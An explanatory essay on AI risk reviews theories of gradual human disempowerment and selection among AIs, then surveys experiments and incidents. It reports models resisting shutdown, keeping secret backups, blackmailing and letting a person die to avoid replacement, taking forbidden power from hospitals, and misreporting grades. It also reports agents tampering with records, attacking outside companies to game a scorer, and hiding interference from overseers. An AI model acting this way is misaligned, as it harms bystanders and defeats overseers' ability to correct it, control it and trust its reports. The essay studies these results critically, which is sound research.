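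One of their examples is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and is often less accountable to its citizens. This example is better evidence about political influence than about living conditions. Kuwait and Qatar depend heavily on oil and gas, and both supply most of their drinking water by desalinating seawater. But both states still need people to run them, so neither is evidence of what a state would do if it needed nobody.

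Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from one in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies stop maintaining farms and supply chains that serve people because other uses pay more. People might be unable to afford food even if they had all the entertainment they wanted.

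Someone who owned a field wouldn't necessarily starve if land prices rose, since they could sell or rent it for more. The danger is greatest for people who own neither land nor shares in AI companies. Owners would face it as well if they became too weak to defend their property, a possibility that Kulveit and his co-authors also raise.

Governments could tax AI companies and give people the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind others.

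In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that people gradually hand over control to AI and die out from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. These are one researcher's guesses, and they depend on AI improving very quickly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This matters because, as long as AI companies need human workers, a society that couldn't feed those workers would also struggle to build more chips.

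### Would selection favour AIs that help people?

Companies copy some AI systems more than others, and those systems become more common whether or not they have a goal of surviving. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this selection makes AI less dangerous. Animals evolved to be selfish because they competed for resources, but people select AI for being useful, which favours systems that are submissive and flatter their users.

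The argument holds only while people do the selecting and can tell what is useful. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. If an AI can get more computing power than its real ability merits by deceiving the people who judge it, evolution favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tests.

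Selection can also spread a harmful trait that nobody rewards, if it tends to occur alongside a trait that is rewarded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that AI agents developed undesirable traits in this way. The researchers designed the market to demonstrate the effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it would happen.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AIs that spend some of their resources on helping people. If the benefit went to everyone, and healthier people supported all AIs equally, the helpful ones would give up resources that their competitors kept. Helping gives an AI an advantage only if people favour the AIs that helped them.

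Suppose that in an ordinary year each selfish copy of an AI becomes two copies, and each helpful copy becomes 1.5 on average. Once a decade, a shared flaw crashes every copy, and people restart only the helpful ones. A family of only selfish copies grows fastest for nine years and then disappears. A family in which half of each generation is helpful grows by 75% in an ordinary year and keeps half its copies after the crash, so it does better over the long run.

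This advantage disappears if people can't tell which copies were helpful or if the AIs can restart themselves. It can also shrink as the number of AIs grows, because people can restart only so many. Lo and Zhao find that selection may favour AIs that give people some help, but not enough to keep them alive. In the model, however, AIs that can't recover without people can't drive humanity to extinction. As the human population shrinks, AIs recover from fewer crashes, so there are fewer of them to do harm.

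### Machine parts that change their surroundings

The theory of substrate-needs convergence makes a much stronger claim, that selection would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable even if the AI started out wanting to protect people. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines. The philosopher Forrest Landry proposed the theory, and Remmelt Ellen has done much to explain it.

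Suppose a machine economy runs many versions of the software that controls its factories, and one version happens to make the surrounding air drier. Machines nearby rust less and last longer, so more factories run that version after a few years. Nobody planned this, but the air keeps getting drier and crops begin to fail.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the general argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

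1. No system can predict everything that its actions will cause.
2. Machines that repair, upgrade and copy themselves will therefore sometimes produce parts that promote their own growth more than the AI intended.
3. Those parts last longer or spread faster, so they become more common.
4. Stopping them all would take more control than any system could have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage.
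6. The machines therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals the AI began with.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. Machines could reuse existing software and factories instead of evolving them from nothing. They could copy code very quickly and build new hardware in days to months, whereas people take decades to grow up. The Earth's present conditions are also far from those that would suit machines best. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish any particular number of years.

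The theory's supporters also claim that this outcome is certain. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, calls lasting control from outside strictly impossible. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the theory is plausible.

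### Can control keep up with selection?

In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, readers and supporters agree that the claim about control, step 4 above, is the crux. Suppose, for example, that one machine part in a million has a harmful variation that lets it make 1% more copies each month than other parts. If nothing interfered, these parts would make up half the total after about 116 years, so an estimate in centuries is not absurd. But an AI would not need perfect control to stop them from spreading. It could do so by finding and removing 12% of them each year, or about 70% if their advantage were 10% a month.

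Ellen answers that removing the parts an AI can detect leaves the undetected ones to spread. This is a serious problem if the AI looks only for faulty parts. But it could also measure the air and water, and if it noticed the air getting drier, it could correct that before finding the cause. Ellen calls it misleading to focus on easily measured conditions, such as temperature and pressure, because countless subtler ones matter too. Slow poisons, for example, might do great harm before anyone noticed. But an AI that cared about people could also monitor their health, and would not need a list of every possible poison to do so.

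*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares the world to three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny error in a prediction grows until the prediction is useless. But control doesn't always require long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather, by repeatedly measuring and correcting the temperature. To prove the theory, its supporters would have to show that no such correction could keep the Earth habitable.

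One critic in the same discussion says that small errors need not build up, since people run complicated systems with very low failure rates and use backups to catch mistakes. A supporter replies by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The example shows that controls can fail, but not that failures must accumulate. Airlines can learn from an accident because other aircraft are still flying, but people might not get a second chance after a failure that affected the whole planet.

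Another critic suspects that the theory is true only over unlimited time, or only for a superintelligence that doesn't monitor itself. The essay's author replies that the theory doesn't assume unlimited time, and that better monitoring wouldn't help because the task itself is impossible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter answered that people must first spend time understanding the argument's overall shape. Without a proof that others can check, the claim of impossibility remains unsupported.

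In the discussion of *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a critic points out that if the theory were true, an AI that cared about people could work this out, warn them about the dangers of building AI, and shut itself down long before 500 years had passed. Supporters of the theory doubt that an AI would keep caring about people for long enough. They assume that its goals would drift quickly, but an AI that wanted to keep its goals could compare each copy with a stored original. That check would be harder for systems that keep learning, because they are supposed to change.

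### Could machines and people live apart?

The claim that machines and people need incompatible conditions rests partly on how companies make chips. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* points out that the process involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But the furnaces and chemicals are inside sealed equipment, and people work in the same building, so needing extreme heat at one point in the process doesn't mean the whole planet has to be hot.

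An AI could also put most of its industry on the Moon, where there is no air or water to corrode metal and there are no people nearby to harm with pollution. This would not solve the problem by itself, since some machines would probably remain on Earth and selection would continue among them. Keeping those machines away from towns wouldn't be enough either, because long-lived gases spread around the world. The AI would have to limit total pollution as well as where it is released.

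*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that sceptics must explain why growing machines would leave any part of the living world alone indefinitely. But supporters who say that coexistence is impossible must rule out every way to achieve it, including an AI deliberately maintaining a boundary. Their theory is more convincing when nobody maintains one, because rival AIs that gave no weight to people would have no reason to remove a component that helped them grow, even if it also dried the air.

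## What experiments and incidents with current systems show

No AI system controls enough industry to dry the air or heat the planet, so nobody can test directly whether a powerful one would do it. Researchers can test whether a present-day model will harm a person, or take something people need, to finish its task or avoid shutdown. These tests provide some evidence of how much weight a model gives to people, but not of what a future AI's mines and power plants would do to rivers and air.

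These experiments also tend to make a model give up far more to spare people than an AI that controlled a solar system might have to. In several of them, a model can spare a person only by accepting its own replacement, and so giving up everything it could still do. A model that fails such a test might still have protected people if that had required almost no sacrifice.

### The executive in the server room

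In its 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling a fictional firm's email. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) recounts the results of one scenario, in which the model reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs.

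In a more extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a dangerous temperature, and the model can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. According to PC Gamer, the instructions included a warning that cancelling "may directly impact occupant safety". On average, the models cancelled the alert in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

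The models' written reasoning often resembled that of Omohundro's chess robot. In a blackmail run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that if the wipe went ahead, "I lose all ability to advance my mandate." Such reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an action. But the models can't simply have overlooked the harm. FOX 5 DC's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* reports that an Anthropic researcher was concerned that they acknowledged the ethical constraints and acted anyway.

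Comparison runs help separate the possible motives. When nothing threatened the models or conflicted with their goals, none of them blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked a document, in 1% of its runs. In another scenario, the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, but the model did not face replacement. All 16 models still leaked secrets, at rates from 4% to 100%, so a threat to survival was not necessary for misconduct.

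The threat of replacement may have been enough to cause harmful behavior, though. Some models had no assigned goal and learned only that a better system with the same goals would replace them. Salib reports that these models also caused harm at high rates. This is harder to explain as instrumental self-preservation, because the replacement would do the same work at least as well. The models may not have believed what they read about the replacement. In one run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the claim "cannot be verified".

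Anthropic built these scenarios to find out whether there are acts that models will not consider, so it deliberately left the models few alternatives. For example, some of the emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind. Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model in charge of real alarms would let someone die. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not observed the blackmail in real use.

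In the scenario, the air and temperature endanger only one man, who wants to replace the model. Letting a stranger suffocate would not have helped the model. The result is therefore evidence that models may remove a threat, but it provides little evidence about whether they would neglect the air of people who don't threaten them.

### Taking power from hospitals

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested a conflict over resources. Four copies of the same model play a 13-turn game, using one unit of power each per turn. A copy that runs out leaves the game for good. The copies can draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from an electricity grid. They are told that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that using it directly harms people, and that it is forbidden. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 games, some of which had extra measures to discourage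 use of the grid.

In the version with the least power, all four copies could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, each copy started with enough power for the whole game and didn't need the grid, but some models used it anyway. When power was most plentiful, the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B drew on the grid about 20 times per game. That gave them nearly 200 units, almost four times as much as four copies use in 13 turns. When power was scarce, they drew on it about 31 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew on the grid in 47% of turns when power was most plentiful and 69% when it was scarce.

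By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never drew power from the grid, even when they were running out. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly when power was scarce. Models that didn't use the grid survived only about half the time, although they could all have survived by sharing the battery properly.

The versions with plenty of power come closest to testing for slight concern, because even a tiny preference for keeping hospitals running should have been enough to pass. Qwen's failure is a bad sign, but it may not show indifference. Qwen is a small model by current standards and may not have worked out that it already had enough power. Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw small models overshoot limited goals in a similar way.

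Adding a little text also changed the behaviour greatly. Moral instructions in the prompt cut Qwen's use of the grid under scarcity from 31 times per game to 21. Telling the model after each use that it felt guilty cut this to 7, and storing those messages in its memory cut it to 4. A model that firmly preferred power to people would presumably not have changed so easily.

The researchers also told the model to survive, so the game can't show that a model with some other goal would try to survive. Their prompt names the harm and forbids it, but an AI that polluted a river as a side effect might have no such warning. A model could therefore obey every rule in this game and still fail to detect that kind of pollution.

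This problem is worse in other survival games. *Survival Games* (2025) puts a robot run by a language model together with two simulated people who need the same food. One version of the prompt instructs the robot to put its own survival first, even if that harms others, so a robot that stole food would be following instructions. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) calls its test a "scenario simulation" and offers the model two choices. It also asks for "superficial thoughts" to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. This setup comes close to asking the model to play a character who hides its real thoughts from users.

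Even describing a situation as a game can change how a model behaves. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two AI agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described a game. Five other models never attacked under either prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and prompt.

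### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

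An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared.

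Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests a less alarming explanation, that the models had received two conflicting orders and couldn't tell which took priority. The researchers ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so a run in which it looked around before complying counted as resistance.

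| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and shutdown comes only after the maths | 100% |

The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini. When Gemini received a warning but still didn't comply, its reasoning was about finishing the problems or saving its answers. The researchers conclude that the original test provides little evidence of a wish to survive for its own sake, though they don't rule out a mild one. They add that resistance could return in a modified test.

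Palisade's researchers accept ambiguity as a possible cause but doubt that it explains everything. They suggest that training may also contribute, because developers often reward models mainly for correct answers in maths and coding. A model trained this way could learn to get around anything that prevents it from reaching the answer, including a shutdown.

A commenter on the DeepMind study objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the model still had a reason to avoid shutdown, but the clearer instructions outweighed it. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help with a task. One of the researchers replied that a model can infer that shutdown would interrupt a particular task without having a general tendency to preserve itself.

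The table fits both views. Gemini did not object to shutdown once it had finished, as we would expect if it valued staying on only as a way to do the maths. This is good evidence that survival was not a final goal, at least in this setting. But the argument about AI risk requires only that survival be an instrumental goal, and a model whose task never ended would never be in the situation described in the last row. The test also put no one in danger, so it doesn't show whether a model that resists shutdown to finish a calculation would hurt someone for the same reason.

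Ambiguous prompts are a weaker explanation for the results of the server room test. When Anthropic added explicit safety rules to its prompts, some models still blackmailed Kyle or cancelled the alert.

Researchers later disagreed about how much these results depend on prompts that stress the importance of the goal. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without such language, and that companies almost never use it. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz say they left it out of their own tests and still found models protecting other models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another AI with which it had interacted well. This is hard to call self-preservation, since protecting the other AI had no obvious benefit for Gemini's own survival. Gemini may have imitated the loyalty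 that people show in its training texts.

### A test, a story or the real thing

A model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With a warning, the share was 89%. Getting round the notice isn't self-preservation if the model does it as part of the task.

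In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers asked models to consider first whether the situation was a test, and the models did less harm in the runs where they suspected it was. Salib infers that models would be more dangerous in the real world. The inference is plausible, but a model can also behave badly because a prompt reads like fiction, without concluding that anyone is testing it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that this is largely what happened with Claude 4. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave the model little practice at acting on its own with tools. They think that when the model read Kyle's emails, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Many of the stories it had learned from were science fiction about dangerous machines.

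In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, as if it no longer had to keep to its usual character. In another, training a model on documents about how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Training the AI on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well only lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the AI to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well and used far less training text.

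This is one company's research on its own models, but it weakens the idea that blackmail follows from having a goal and facing shutdown. The same kind of model, trained differently, usually behaved well under the same threat. Even if the model that cancelled Kyle's alert was only playing a villain, the harm to him would be the same.

### What newer models do

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the company's agentic misalignment tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with several companies' models and found no harmful actions in any of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method. The researchers think a real test now requires harder, less widely known scenarios.

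These zeros may overstate how well the models behave, for two reasons. First, Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Second, models may recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the activity inside the model that represents being tested. Recognising the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, but 7% is still far below the rates that leading models reached in 2025.

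Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in 14 recent models. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted those scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using their failure rates to rank models or predict behaviour in real use. Most of the rates come from 20 runs per model.

One of their cases does look like self-preservation. A simulated Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, the agent reasoned that it couldn't "risk being deleted" and published a backup of its memory files. After the operator told it to take the backup down, it kept a secret copy. It deceived the operator but didn't hurt anyone.

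In another scenario, a research agent had to help train a second model in a way that the agent believed would stop that model from withdrawing its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes interfered openly. The agents that interfered were putting another AI's supposed interests above their orders, and their own survival wasn't at stake.

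A grading experiment bears on whether models protect their goals as well as their existence. Claude models were asked whether another Claude model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was "no". When told that a "no" would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts, compared with 17% when told that a "yes" would have this effect.

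Mythos seems to have been protecting its values so that future models would share them, and those values favoured people. An AI that protects its goals in this way doesn't necessarily endanger anyone's air or water. But its developers couldn't rely on its reports to find out whether its goals were wrong, and they would have trouble correcting it if they were.

The same study includes many harms that do not involve self-preservation. In one test, a dishonest founder asks his AI assistant to tidy up records that could expose him, and an assistant that complies harms his investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

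### Real incidents

A few AI agents have harmed people or companies outside simulations, but they do not seem to have done so to survive. According to Lynch and colleagues, after a volunteer who maintains a software project rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to get him to accept the code.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real companies during tests meant to involve fictional ones. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise was still a simulation. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that its target was real. These cases make it less reassuring to excuse a model's harmful behavior in a test because it knew it was being tested, since a model that mistakes the real world for a test can do damage even if harm isn't its goal.

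In the largest incident, which took place the same month, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

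To get a passing grade, hundreds of agents attacked a company that had no part in their tasks, even though they recognised that the attack was outside what they had been asked to do. They did not need a wish to stay switched on to do this. The incident supports the claim that an AI pursuing a narrow goal may take what it needs from bystanders, but these agents were seeking information, and nobody's water or food depended on it.

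METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the record, so its account of the motives of the agents it studied is provisional. Some of the studied agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This fits badly with the idea that AI agents put themselves first.
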